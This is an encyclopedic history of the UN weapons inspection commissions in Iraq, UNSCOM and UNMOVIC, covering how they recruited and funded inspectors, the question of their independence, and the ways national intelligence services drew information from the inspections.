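# UNSCOM and UNMOVIC: staffing UN weapons inspections in Iraq and keeping them independent of intelligence services

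## The two UN commissions that inspected Iraq

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) and its successor, the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), were inspection bodies that the UN Security Council created to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles and to keep it from acquiring more. UNSCOM worked in Iraq from 1991 to 1998. UNMOVIC replaced it in December 1999, but Iraq did not let its inspectors in until November 2002. They worked until March 2003, days before the American-led invasion. Governments lent UNSCOM nearly all its experts and kept paying them, while UNMOVIC hired its own. The change came in response to years of Iraqi complaints that UNSCOM was spying for the United States. Some of UNSCOM's work, including intercepting Iraqi communications, did serve national intelligence services.

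### What resolution 687 demanded

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition drove its army out early the next year. The UN Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in *Resolution 687 (1991)*, adopted on 3 April 1991 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the Council to back its decisions with force. Iraq had to accept unconditionally the "destruction, removal, or rendering harmless" of all its chemical and biological weapons, the related agents, laboratories and factories, and every ballistic missile with a range above 150 kilometres. It had fifteen days to declare what it owned and where. A Special Commission would then inspect the declared sites and any others it chose. Iraq also had to promise never to acquire such weapons again, and the Council asked for a plan to keep checking that it complied.

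The Security Council gave responsibility for nuclear weapons to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna-based organisation that already inspected nuclear plants in many countries, including Iraq, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iraq had to place all material usable in a nuclear weapon under the agency's exclusive control. But UNSCOM had to assist the agency and choose any undeclared sites for it to search.

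Unlike the IAEA, which already had inspectors and procedures, UNSCOM had very little to build on. UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007) points out that nobody had ever run an international inspection system for chemical weapons, biological weapons or missiles. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons has no inspection provisions, and diplomats in Geneva were still negotiating the one against chemical weapons. UNSCOM nonetheless had a team in Iraq by June 1991, a month after the IAEA's first visit.

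An exchange of letters between the UN and Iraq in May 1991 gave UNSCOM inspectors the right to go anywhere without notice, copy records, interview people, take samples and photograph from the air. Jonathan Tucker, a former UNSCOM inspector, called this the most intrusive international inspection regime ever put into practice in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (1996). He reports that Iraq signed only after heavy pressure from the Security Council, including an implicit threat of renewed military action.

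Under the resolution, the embargo on Iraq's exports, mainly oil, would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament. The inspectors' findings therefore directly affected the country's income, and Iraq had good reason to care who the inspectors were and whom they answered to.

### From 1991 to 2007

Many Council members and inspectors expected the work to take no more than a year, according to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, the last chapter of the Compendium. The Council ended the inspection mandate sixteen years later. A United Nations chronology covers events up to July 1998. Most later dates come from the Compendium and the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* (2003), a collection of the Council's resolutions.

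| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 April 1991 | The Council adopts resolution 687. Iraq accepts it three days later. |
| 18 April 1991 | Iraq declares some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles, and denies having a biological weapons programme. |
| June 1991 | UNSCOM carries out its first inspection. |
| March 1992 | Iraq admits to more missiles and chemical weapons, most of which it had destroyed in 1991 without telling the inspectors. |
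| November 1993 | Iraq accepts long-term monitoring. |
| July and August 1995 | Iraq admits to an offensive biological weapons programme. Hussein Kamel, the general in charge of its weapons programmes, leaves for Jordan, and Iraq hands over a large cache of hidden documents. |
| November 1997 | Iraq orders UNSCOM's American personnel out. Inspectors return eight days later, after Russian mediation. |
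| 31 October 1998 | Iraq ends all cooperation with UNSCOM. |
| 16 December 1998 | UNSCOM withdraws its inspectors. |
| March 1999 | The Amorim panel, which the Council had asked for advice on disarmament in Iraq, reports under the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim. |
| 17 December 1999 | The Council replaces UNSCOM with UNMOVIC in resolution 1284. |
| 8 November 2002 | The Council gives Iraq "a final opportunity" to comply in resolution 1441. |
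| 27 November 2002 | UNMOVIC begins inspecting. |
| 17 March 2003 | The UN withdraws its inspectors. The invasion follows within days. |
| 29 June 2007 | The Council ends the mandates of UNMOVIC and of the IAEA in Iraq. |

UNSCOM withdrew from Iraq in December 1998, just before several days of American and British air strikes, and its inspectors never returned, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Iraq*.

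The Security Council ended UNMOVIC's mandate in 2007. Russia abstained because UNMOVIC had never certified that Iraq was free of banned weapons, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors' Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1* (2007). Demetrius Perricos, UNMOVIC's last head, told the Council that it would have to live with a "residue of uncertainty". The American representative said that the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, had established that no significant stockpile existed.

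### Disarmament and monitoring

The inspectors had two jobs, disarmament and monitoring. Disarmament assumes that forbidden weapons exist, and inspectors have to find them, count them and see them destroyed. Monitoring covers legitimate sites, such as pesticide plants and vaccine laboratories. Much of the equipment there is "dual-use", meaning that it can also serve a weapons programme, and inspectors check that nobody has used it for one.

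UNSCOM mostly used different people for disarmament and monitoring. Disarmament teams flew in for a particular mission, typically about two weeks long, and then disbanded. From 1994, monitoring teams lived in Baghdad, regularly visited factories and watched dozens of them through cameras.

The hardest part of disarmament turned out to be accounting for what Iraq had once possessed. Iraq had destroyed missiles, chemical munitions and paperwork on its own in 1991, so inspectors had to reconstruct its past holdings from fragments, documents and interviews. UNMOVIC concluded that a full accounting had become impossible. Some of this work looks more like auditing than weapons science. Iraq at first declared that only ten scientists had worked on its biological programme, when the true number of scientists and senior technicians was above 150. UNSCOM staff inferred that Iraq was hiding its middle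 managers because the list included top officials and technical staff but hardly anyone in between.

The Al Hakam plant, in the desert southwest of Baghdad, shows why monitoring requires inspectors who understand weapons. Iraq said the plant made a bacterial pesticide and a protein supplement for animal feed. Tucker describes how the inspectors examined the spray drier on the pesticide line and worked out what size of particle it could produce. The particles were too fine to settle on crops but about right for a germ weapon, which has to stay in the air and get deep into the lungs. A chemist who had never thought about biological weapons would have missed this. Documents later confirmed that Al Hakam had been built for germ warfare, and UNSCOM demolished it in 1996.

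Al Hakam also shows that the two jobs were hard to separate in practice, since a plant that Iraq presented as civilian was later listed for demolition. The Amorim panel recommended combining the two jobs, and UNMOVIC's mandate did so.

Very few people can do this work well. UNMOVIC reported that both commissions struggled to find chemical process engineers, fermenter experts, munitions specialists and missile engineers. People who have produced chemical or biological agents in bulk and put them into weapons are even rarer, and they come from a handful of states. The commissions also had continuing trouble finding interpreters who could follow technical Arabic and its local jargon. Not every inspector needed a weapons background, and UNMOVIC found that people from countries without weapons programs brought other skills and a different point of view that could temper a team's judgment. But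 an inspectorate without any weapons makers would have been close to useless. Nearly all of them had at some point worked for a government with its own interest in Iraq.

### How a person can work for an inspectorate

An inspectorate can recruit such people in several ways, the quickest of which is to borrow them. A seconded inspector is on loan from a government, which remains the employer and pays the salary. The UN's term "cost-free expert" describes much the same arrangement, in which a government provides the person's services without charge. Nearly all of UNSCOM's experts fitted both descriptions. UNSCOM paid for their travel and daily expenses, but each government decided whether to send the same person again.

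Hiring staff directly is slower. Under a fixed-term contract, the UN employs and pays a person for a set period, and the head of the inspectorate can decline to renew the contract if the work is poor. UNMOVIC staffed its New York headquarters this way. For the field, it added a roster of trained experts who kept their ordinary jobs and received short UN contracts when it called them to inspect. A roster inspector works for the UN only during a mission, and their regular employer may well be a government laboratory.

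The contract matters because of two articles in the United Nations Charter. Under Article 100, UN staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government or other outside authority, and member states promise not to try to influence them. People who work under this rule are international civil servants. Under Article 101, the Secretary-General appoints staff according to rules set by the General Assembly, and the "paramount consideration" is efficiency, competence and integrity. The UN must also pay "due regard" to recruiting from as many countries as possible, but this comes second. The two aims are compatible in most UN offices, but they conflict in weapons inspection because so few countries have the specialists.

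Article 100 applies to "the staff", which included UNMOVIC's people on both long and short contracts. UNSCOM's borrowed inspectors were "experts on mission" instead, though UNSCOM gave them nearly the same rule, telling them to take no instructions from anyone outside the UN. Tucker thought that national interests still influenced the thinking of many of them, "if only unconsciously". UNMOVIC said it was sometimes hard to demonstrate that people on loan were accountable only to the commission. A UN contract does not remove an inspector's national loyalties, but it does mean that the inspector's salary and next assignment no longer depend on a government at home.

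### Three meanings of independence

UNMOVIC lists "complete independence" among the prerequisites for a UN inspection agency. The phrase covers at least three kinds of independence, and an agency can have one without the others.

One kind of independence is that of the staff, which depends on who pays the inspectors and who can give them orders. The employer matters much more than the original source of the money. According to UNMOVIC's *Basic facts* (2002), a small share of Iraq's oil revenue paid for the commission. That did not make its inspectors answerable to Baghdad, because the UN held the money and signed the contracts.

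Even an inspectorate with trustworthy staff may depend on a government for equipment and for information about where to look. UNSCOM surveyed Iraq with a U-2 spy plane on loan from the United States. Its chief inspectors could look at satellite photographs, but its analysts could not keep them. It sent samples to national laboratories, in several cases to just one, and Iraq disputed some of the results. UNSCOM was never completely dependent, however. It kept the U-2's film for its own analysis, and by 1996 its own unit in New York was choosing most of the suspect sites for surprise inspections. UNMOVIC bought most of its own equipment but also relied on surveillance aircraft that governments supplied free of charge.

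UNMOVIC's inspectors wrote that an agency has to be independent "as well as be seen to be", but an agency cannot fully control whether the inspected state sees it that way. In January 1998 Iraq stopped working with an UNSCOM team, saying it contained too many Americans and Britons. The United Nations chronology calls this a pretext. Trevor Findlay, a specialist in treaty verification, similarly writes in the Arms Control Association's *The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* that Iraq, already annoyed by UNSCOM's intrusiveness, used the wider spying allegations as an excuse to expel inspectors.

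A government with something to hide gains by questioning the inspectors' motives whether or not the inspectors are honest, so its complaints are poor evidence of who controls the staff or the information. But the complaints can be true, and a suspicious government can damage inspections even when they are false. UNMOVIC observed that the inspectors still relied on Iraq's cooperation, even with a united Security Council and a military threat behind them.

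## How UNSCOM borrowed its inspectors from governments

UNSCOM recruited staff by asking governments for them. Ewen Buchanan, a Briton who joined its New York staff in September 1995, described his recruitment in an interview for the Yale-UN Oral History (2001). UNSCOM had asked the British Foreign Office to find a replacement for an official named Tim Trevan. Buchanan had worked for the Foreign Office, including at the embassy in Washington, but had quit. A former colleague still at the Foreign Office asked whether he would like the job and said the Foreign Office would pay him. He accepted, and the British government paid him to work at UN headquarters even though he was not in its diplomatic service.

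Most of the people UNSCOM borrowed were technical specialists, and most came for weeks rather than years. Many worked at national defence laboratories. According to an August 1992 Los Angeles Times article, *U.N. Inspectors’ Work, Ties to U.S. Shrouded in Mystery*, they included German army sappers who had spent their careers disposing of chemical weapons left over from the Second World War. Others were American and Soviet experts who had checked missile silos under arms control treaties, and radio technicians from New Zealand who could repair a satellite telephone in the desert.

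### From the request to the flight home

UNSCOM's analysts in New York planned each mission around a specific task, such as listing all the dual-use equipment at one factory, and then worked out whom to send. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer who led or joined about forty inspections, said in another interview for the Yale-UN Oral History (1998) that the planners considered how large an area the team had to search, how many sites it would visit and how long it would stay. A search for documents needed translators who could skim Arabic quickly, and perhaps computer specialists. A large compound needed people at the gates to watch for departing vehicles. Most teams also needed a medic, because of the heat, and someone to check for unexploded bombs. Tucker reports that teams ranged from three people to more than fifty.

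At first, governments had a lot of say over who filled these places. When UNSCOM announced a missile inspection, for instance, governments would nominate missile experts. Ritter recalled that when the United States supplied satellite pictures of suspicious vehicles, it also recommended how many people to send and how to organise them, so it was almost running the inspection. He said that he and others objected, and that UNSCOM took full charge of its teams from 1992.

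The British government described the formal position differently. In October 1991 a minister, Douglas Hogg, told Parliament that UNSCOM's executive chairman chose its inspectors, according to Hansard (1991), the official record of debates. The two accounts are compatible, because the chairman could choose only from people governments were willing to lend.

The chosen inspectors flew from their home countries to Bahrain, where UNSCOM had a field office. There they signed papers that bound them to the UN and received a cash advance and a blue UN certificate to use in Iraq instead of a passport. The chief inspector organised them into a team and prepared them for the mission, with technical briefings from an expert sent from New York. From August 1991 German military aircraft flew the teams on to an air base about 70 kilometres west of Baghdad. Before that, UNSCOM leased a Romanian national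 airline plane that Tucker describes as "barely airworthy".

In Baghdad the chief inspector first met Iraqi officials to present the team's credentials and explain its purpose. The team then spent about two weeks travelling to sites by bus, Land Rover or helicopter, with Iraqi escorts who filmed its visits and interviews. The chief inspector held a final meeting to press for answers to open questions. The team flew back to Bahrain, went through a debriefing and wrote its report, and then its members went home to their usual jobs.

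Lending governments kept paying their inspectors' salaries, and the UN gave each inspector about $100 a day for hotels and other local expenses. The table below, based on accounts by Buchanan, Ritter and Tucker, shows how UNSCOM and its supporters divided some of the other costs.

| Item | Who paid |
|---|---|
| Salaries of inspectors and nearly all professional staff in New York | The governments that lent them |
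| Salaries of secretaries, accounts staff and travel clerks | UNSCOM, through the UN payroll |
| Air fares and about $100 a day in Iraq | UNSCOM |
| Transport aircraft and helicopters, until 1996 | Germany |
| U-2 surveillance flights | United States |
| Protective suits and gas masks | France |
| Computers | United Kingdom |

### Why UNSCOM chose loans

UNSCOM had to start almost at once, and the UN's normal hiring procedures could not have produced a team by June 1991. Buchanan said the UN could take six months to buy a photocopier, whereas a government would deliver computers the day after UNSCOM asked. UNSCOM recruited people in much the same way. It answered directly to the Security Council and stood outside the regular UN Secretariat, so it could ignore the usual rules and ask a government for a photo interpreter for six months, for example. Buchanan suspected some other UN staff envied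 this freedom.

Few people expected the work to last more than a year, and Buchanan remembered hearing that it would take six months. Building a permanent staff made little sense for such a short job. A missile engineer probably would not have resigned from a government laboratory to take it, but could easily go to Iraq for two weeks and then return.

UNSCOM also had no budget for salaries. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired it from its creation until 1997, told the Security Council in October 1991 that it still had no formally approved budget, no assurance of adequate funds, and only short-term staff posts. UNMOVIC quotes his report in its own history and concludes that the lack of a budget forced UNSCOM to rely on people and equipment that governments provided free.

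### Donations, frozen assets and oil

Member states' dues fund most UN bodies, but UNSCOM received none. The Security Council had decided that Iraq should eventually pay UNSCOM's costs. Until it did, Ekéus had to raise the money himself, which took up much of his time. Inspectors called his fundraising trips "Operation Tin Cup", according to Ritter. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Japan, Britain and the United States gave cash. Ritter said the Americans promised never to let UNSCOM run out of money, but did not want to be its only funder and so pushed Ekéus to find others.

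The Security Council found another source of money in 1992, when Resolution 778 asked governments that held frozen Iraqi assets to transfer some of them to the UN. No country could contribute more than half of the planned $400 million. The United States provided the maximum, about $200 million. UNSCOM received roughly $60 million of that and spent it on air fares, office costs and support staff wages. Buchanan said the money ran out after three or four years, and UNSCOM went back to relying on donations, mainly from the Gulf states.

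UNSCOM's finances became secure only when Iraq began selling oil again. Resolution 986, adopted in 1995, let Iraq export a limited amount of oil to pay for food and other humanitarian supplies, with the UN controlling the proceeds. Iraq accepted the terms in 1996 and started exporting that December. UNSCOM's share was 0.8 per cent, so under the original limit of about $2 billion of oil every six months it could expect about $16 million. Its cash costs over the same period were $15 to $16 million, and Buchanan said the 0.8 per cent figure was based on them. The United Nations puts the costs slightly lower, at $25 to $30 million a year rather than $30 to $32 million.

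The Council later allowed Iraq to sell more oil but did not change the percentage. UNSCOM's income rose with Iraq's exports, and the commission began to take in much more than it spent.

Paul Hatt (2001), in *Misunderestimated Arms Control*, thought that years of scarce and uncertain funding hurt morale at UNSCOM and probably limited the scope of some inspections, but never stopped it from doing its main tasks. Hatt was a British defence ministry official who spent about three years as one of UNSCOM's commissioners, the specialists and diplomats who met twice a year to advise its chairman. He doubted that another inspectorate could survive for long on such finances, because qualified people would not stay.

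### Why the loans continued

UNSCOM went on borrowing inspectors until its last mission in 1998, even though oil money could have paid for a staff of its own. At first the new income was too small. The $16 million covered UNSCOM's existing cash costs, which did not include inspectors' salaries. The United Nations estimates that the people, aircraft and equipment that governments provided were worth about twice UNSCOM's cash spending, or $50 to $60 million a year. To pay for all of this itself, UNSCOM would have needed about three times its income, or 2.4 per cent of Iraq's oil sales instead of 0.8. Salaries were only part of that sum, which also covered aircraft, but UNSCOM had almost nothing left over for salaries.

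This explanation is weaker for the later period, when UNSCOM had a surplus and could pay for services it had previously accepted as gifts. UNMOVIC gives the example of aircraft and helicopters, which UNSCOM began to charter. The chartered aircraft replaced some of those provided by governments, but UNSCOM still used the governments' experts.

Ritter's career suggests that UN hiring rules were part of the reason. He joined in September 1991 for three months, after a call from his former boss, a US Army colonel who was then UNSCOM's operations officer. UNSCOM extended his stay, and the UN then hired him, which made him one of the few professionals on its payroll. He left in early 1994. When UNSCOM wanted him back permanently the following year, new UN staffing rules prevented the UN from rehiring him. The US Department of Defense paid him instead, and every six months UNSCOM had to ask the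 American government to renew the arrangement. Ritter said the UN had always been meant to take over his salary. He stayed until August 1998, more than a year and a half after the oil money began to arrive.

One man's account cannot explain the whole policy. UNSCOM probably also had little reason to reorganise while it still hoped to finish soon. It was used to borrowing inspectors, which was cheap, and a permanent staff would have required new posts in a body that was supposed to close.

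### How many people came, and from where

The number of inspectors is hard to establish. In August 1992 the Los Angeles Times counted 900 technicians, scientists and analysts from more than 35 countries, who had gone on more than forty missions. The United Nations says that by the end of 1999 more than 1,000 people from over 40 countries had served on inspection teams, and UNSCOM had sent out more than 250 missions. Taken literally, these figures mean that UNSCOM found nearly all its inspectors in the first year and a half, which is hard to believe. The newspaper may have counted people again each time they went, or the UN's true total may be well above 1,000. Buchanan spoke of "thousands". Far fewer worked at any one time. UNSCOM had just over 100 inspectors and support staff in November 1997, according to IPS's *U.N. Seeks Diversity for Weapons Monitors in Iraq* (1997).

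A breakdown by nationality is harder still to find. When a member of the House of Lords asked for one in November 1997, the British government replied that it had no such list and that the matter was one for UNSCOM's chairman (Hansard, 1997). Tucker names the ten countries that supplied most of the experts during the first five years: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, New Zealand, Russia, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Half of them are mainly English-speaking, and Russia is the only one outside the West.

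The imbalance was greater in the senior positions. Ritter said that when UNSCOM looked for the best person for a job, it usually chose an American or a Briton. It gave them the important posts and spread the less important ones among other countries. He said UNSCOM had tried picking leaders by nationality, but some did so badly that Americans and Britons had to take over. Ritter was an American in a senior post, so he was not a neutral judge of whether Americans deserved such posts.

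Buchanan also acknowledged a bias towards "western Anglo-Saxon teams", which he attributed to other governments' refusal to help. UNSCOM asked many of them for people, but they said they could not spare any, could not afford to send any, or had none with the right skills. China offered no experts until 1997, and Ritter recalled that India did not want to take part.

The expense of lending inspectors must have made the imbalance worse. A government that lent one lost a specialist and still had to pay the salary, which a rich country could afford far more easily than a poor one. UN salaries would have removed that obstacle, but countries without weapons experts would still have had none to lend.

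Iraq objected to the imbalance, complaining that Americans dominated the teams. In November 1997 Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekéus, rejected the complaint as "distasteful and wrong". Within days he told UNSCOM's commissioners that the teams might draw on more countries, IPS reported.

### What borrowing did to the quality of the work

Borrowing worked very well at first. Many governments sent their best experts, according to UNMOVIC, and UNSCOM got specialists it could not have trained itself. These early teams and their successors destroyed or made harmless 48 Scud missiles and 690 tonnes of chemical agents, along with other weapons and equipment, according to a British defence ministry tally cited by Hatt. He adds that this was more than the bombing destroyed in the 1991 war.

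As the years passed, governments became more inclined to send less experienced people. UNMOVIC does not say why, but laboratories that could spare their best chemists for a short emergency were probably less willing to do so when the requests continued for seven years. Hatt warns future inspectorates against taking people who are only in it for the money, such as those between jobs or fresh from university. He includes this among the lessons that UNSCOM's experience supported particularly well, which suggests that UNSCOM had encountered some people like this.

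UNSCOM also had trouble getting the same inspectors back. Those who had visited a factory once were not always available for the follow-up visit, and their replacements spent much of their time learning about the site and the Iraqis who ran it. This was a serious weakness because the work could depend on one technical detail, as it had at Al Hakam. Tucker considered inspectors who had served on several missions especially valuable. UNSCOM kept a small core of such people and repeatedly called on the best of them.

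A government could refuse to let even a valued inspector return to UNSCOM. At the end of 1994, UNSCOM wanted Ritter for a sensitive project, but he was back in the Marine Corps, which did not want to let him go. The US government would not tell the Marine Corps why UNSCOM needed him. The dispute lasted about six months, until Ritter resigned from the Marines and the Department of Defense agreed to fund him.

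According to UNMOVIC, UNSCOM gave its chief inspectors three days of training in Bahrain and gave other inspectors none, an approach UNMOVIC describes as "learning on the job". Ritter and Tucker both mention training for whole teams in Bahrain, but they seem to mean preparation for a particular mission. Inspectors could learn there what to look for at a certain factory, but they had little time to learn general skills such as questioning a reluctant manager or searching a building systematically, which a brilliant chemist may never have needed before. Hatt thought inspectors should arrive with their scientific expertise and then receive specific training for the mission.

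The small staff in New York was also short of people. The experts who planned inspections also had to analyse the results, and they often went to Iraq as chief inspectors. After 1994 they had little time to study the huge quantities of information coming in from outside sources. UNSCOM had no formal system for choosing the heads of the chemical, biological and missile groups, so whoever had been there longest took charge.

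### Secrecy, loyalty and the suspicions of 1992

UNSCOM required its borrowed inspectors to be discreet as well as to take no orders from governments. The Los Angeles Times reported that they had orders never to speak to the press or reveal anything about their backgrounds. The UN said this was to protect them and their families. In the summer of 1992, Ekéus briefed a Baghdad-bound team in Bahrain and reminded its members to tell the Iraqis nothing about their training or personal lives. UNSCOM later marked internal documents "UNSCOM-Sensitive", restricted their circulation and allowed only chief inspectors to talk to journalists.

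UNSCOM could do little to enforce any of this. It could send an inspector home or decline to invite them again, but it did not control their pay or career, and sending someone home risked offending a country whose help it needed. Hatt advised future inspectorates to remove unsuitable people however their governments reacted. He also thought that an inspectorate should pay its inspectors' salaries, to make clear whom they worked for.

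No rule could prevent the unconscious national bias that Tucker noticed among inspectors. A person can refuse every instruction from home and still see Iraq as their own government does. But Tucker also observed that people from different countries usually formed a close team quickly and came to identify strongly with the UN mission. Both observations are probably right. Inspectors could be loyal to the UN and still bring national assumptions to ambiguous evidence, which is a good reason to mix nationalities on a team.

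Iraq accused inspectors of spying within months of the first inspection. In September 1991 its soldiers held a nuclear inspection team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors refused to give up documents about a nuclear weapon design. David Kay, an American, led the team. From the car park, the inspectors reported their findings directly to the US State Department by satellite telephone, and the UN later apologised. Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, called Kay a CIA agent. The accusation may have been false, but by reporting directly to the State Department the inspectors had given Iraq good reason to ask whom they worked for.

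In July 1992 Iraq refused to let an UNSCOM team into the Agriculture Ministry in Baghdad, where UNSCOM believed there were documents about missiles. Iraqi officials said that two American team leaders, Karen Jansen and Mark Silver, were CIA agents who had come to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. After a standoff of more than two weeks and the threat of military action, Ekéus agreed to send in Germans, Swiss, Swedes and Finns, whose countries had not fought in the Gulf War. Members of the US Congress criticised the compromise. Ekéus insisted that Americans would take part in future missions, but Iraq had learned that objecting to inspectors' nationalities could change who was sent.

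Kay told the Los Angeles Times that none of the inspectors was spying on Iraq, but he acknowledged that earlier teams had included technicians on loan from intelligence agencies, and said UNSCOM needed people with their skills. He also thought the secrecy about inspectors' backgrounds had done more harm than good. "By remaining silent, you simply confirm what everyone already believes," he said. Even the UN official in Bahrain who was supposed to speak for UNSCOM complained that its driver knew more about the mission than he did. Kay had left the inspections in January 1992, partly because he felt that being accused of working for the CIA had made it impossible for him to return to Baghdad.

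## How information from the inspections reached national intelligence services

In 1992 the argument was about whether particular inspectors, such as Kay, worked for the CIA. It widened to UNSCOM as a whole in January 1999, three weeks after UNSCOM left Iraq, when American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's guards. American officials confirmed much of this within two days. In March the Washington Post described another eavesdropping operation, which the United States had apparently hidden from UNSCOM.

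Governments got information from the inspections in at least five ways, and UNSCOM had set up several of them itself.

| Channel | Period | Who approved it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-2 and satellite photographs, briefings and debriefings | 1991 to 1998 | UNSCOM's chairmen, except for many private debriefings | Known at the time; Ritter supplies most of the detail |
| Scanners that inspectors carried | 1996 to early 1998 | Ekéus, then Butler | American officials confirmed it |
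| Automated American listening devices | From March 1998 | Butler, according to Ritter | American officials confirmed it; Butler denied handing over control |
| Antennas hidden in UNSCOM's camera system | From 1996 | Nobody at UNSCOM, as far as is known | Unnamed American officials and documents |
| CIA officers on inspection teams | From 1992 | UNSCOM knew of at least some | American officials confirmed that they took part; Ritter alone suggests a link to a coup |

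### Why the search for weapons led to Saddam's guards

By the mid-1990s UNSCOM believed that Iraq had a special organisation for hiding weapons and documents. Ritter, who led the search for it, called it the "concealment mechanism". In his Yale-UN interview he said that Saddam's personal secretary, Abed Hamid Mahmoud, ran it through tiny cells that did not know about one another. When a cell wanted to move something, the Special Republican Guard lent it trucks and soldiers, who did not know what they were moving.

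Israel gave UNSCOM the first clear outline of this concealment system in 1994, and Hussein Kamel added details after he left for Jordan in August 1995. According to TIME, he told the CIA that the Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization ran it. Both also protected Saddam and his palaces.

Iraqi guards used the same encrypted radio frequencies to hide weapons and to protect the president, officials told Thomas Lippman and Barton Gellman of the Washington Post. Anyone listening for an order to move a missile part would therefore also hear how the guards protected the president. Per Klevnas reproduced the Post article, dated 8 January 1999, in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*

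Inspectors had the same problem when they searched offices. Ritter had to learn what the Special Republican Guard did on an ordinary day before he could show that it had helped to hide something. He could then ask why it had sent out three trucks and fifteen soldiers just as some documents were being moved, and demand to see the logbooks. Iraq complained that inspectors had studied maps of troop movements, telecommunications networks, ciphers and the correspondence of security officers. When his interviewer, James Sutterlin, read out the list, Ritter said he had done all of it and more, because Iraq had scattered parts of its weapons programmes across the country.

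Even an inspector who cared only about weapons would therefore collect information that could help someone kill or overthrow Saddam. Ekéus told members of the Security Council about this risk in early 1997, according to Lippman and Gellman. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the Clinton administration later argued that Iraq alone was to blame, because the same institutions guarded both the weapons and the regime. This is a good answer to the complaint that UNSCOM studied the guards, but it does not explain why a foreign government should keep the information that UNSCOM did not need.

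### Spy planes, Gateway and debriefings

The United States saw every U-2 photograph UNSCOM ordered, and it could tell from the requests which sites UNSCOM was interested in. UNSCOM's Information Assessment Unit, a small office that Ritter helped to set up in New York in late 1991, listed the places it wanted photographed. The State Department passed the list to the Pentagon, and the US Air Force flew the mission from Taif in Saudi Arabia. The film then went to Washington, where American analysts processed and examined it and sent UNSCOM prints and written reports.

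The new unit needed people who could read such photographs, and the UN had none. Ritter pointed out in Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* that professional photo analysts work for military or civilian intelligence agencies, so UNSCOM had to borrow analysts from them. He said the unit's bland name was "Ekeus speak for an intelligence capability".

The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia set up an office called Gateway in Bahrain, where inspectors gathered before flying to Baghdad. The United States controlled and paid for it. Inspectors went there for secure briefings and could sometimes see satellite pictures only a few hours old. At first the Americans showed these pictures only to other Americans. Ritter said that he and his colleagues threatened to stop using Gateway, and that the United States then let UNSCOM decide who needed to see the pictures, including Russians and French.

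Gateway also helped debrief the teams when they came back. The information went to the governments involved, whose analysts studied it in their own countries and sent their conclusions to UNSCOM in New York. Gateway was supposed to be discreet, but it stood across a lagoon from the Iraqi embassy, and Ritter said its secrecy had become a joke.

Many inspectors told their own governments what they had seen. They had signed an agreement not to do this without permission from the chairman, Ekéus. He knew that a missile expert on a government's payroll could hardly refuse to answer its questions, so he gave permission to governments that were open about it. Ritter thought this was naive. He said that every inspector on loan from a government gave it a private debriefing, as did many academics and people from industry, but that "you didn't mind it when the government's on your side."

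Ritter objected strongly to inspectors sharing information with the Russian government. He said Moscow put some inspectors on teams solely to collect information, and that Russian embassy officials questioned them in Baghdad and then briefed Tariq Aziz. He also said he had received American and British reports of France passing information to Iraq. If he was right, Iraq was benefiting from leaks while it complained about spies. He is the only source for these claims and was not neutral, but they are a reminder that the United States was not the only country interested in what inspectors knew.

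After a large seizure, UNSCOM had more Arabic documents than it could translate, so it also sent bundles of them to France, Russia, Britain and the United States. It kept the most sensitive papers in New York, where it still relied on translators from governments it trusted.

Ekéus passed on some information in person. He told Jean Krasno in the *Yale-UN Oral History* (1998) that Thomas Pickering, the American ambassador to the UN in 1991, used to come up to his office during breaks in Security Council meetings to hear the latest news. When other Council members asked why Pickering was so well informed, Ekéus answered that he could not go round knocking on all their doors.

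American intelligence agencies missed this access after they lost it. The CIA admitted in a report, quoted in Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (2000), that without people in Iraq, neither the UN nor the United States could easily assess the country's weapons programmes.

UNSCOM's cooperation with Israel was much more sensitive. In April 1991 UNSCOM asked some 185 governments what they knew of Iraq's weapons, and Israel sent three pages. Israel gave more to the United States and asked it to pass the information on to UNSCOM. American rules prevented this unless the United States could confirm the information from its own sources, so the reports piled up in Washington, according to Ritter. He wanted to go to the Israelis directly. Ekéus warned him, "If this gets out, we're dead," but in October 1994 let him visit Israel with a Russian and a German colleague.

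Ritter suggested to the Israelis that they study U-2 film together. American analysts had concentrated on fixed sites, whereas the Israelis had long experience of finding things that moved, such as a particular vehicle in a convoy. The film would also give Israeli intelligence a reason to release other information that helped explain the pictures. The joint work began in July 1995.

Ritter told Frontline that the United States had approved in writing each request to take film to Israel, but that the FBI later investigated him for espionage. Lippman and Gellman confirm that the Justice Department looked into allegations that he had improperly given Israel classified information. The cooperation is not in doubt, since *Iraq Disarmed* (Ekéus, 2023) has a chapter called "Working with Israel". UNSCOM's chairman and the United States let Israel study detailed photographs of Iraq, which regarded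 Israel as an enemy.

### Inspectors with scanners

UNSCOM began to intercept Iraqi communications itself in 1996. On a visit to Israel the year before, Ritter had proposed that Israeli intelligence provide portable recorders and commercial scanners that could search all radio frequencies. Ekéus approved these "special collection missions", according to Lippman and Gellman. TIME says the inspectors carried the scanners around Iraq in backpacks.

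In *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Boston Globe, 1999), Colum Lynch dates the start of the eavesdropping to February 1996. He describes inspectors in UNSCOM's Baghdad headquarters listening to radios, mobile phones and walkie-talkies, and writes that the United States supplied the scanners. The accounts may describe different parts of the same operation, but in all of them UNSCOM's own people did the listening.

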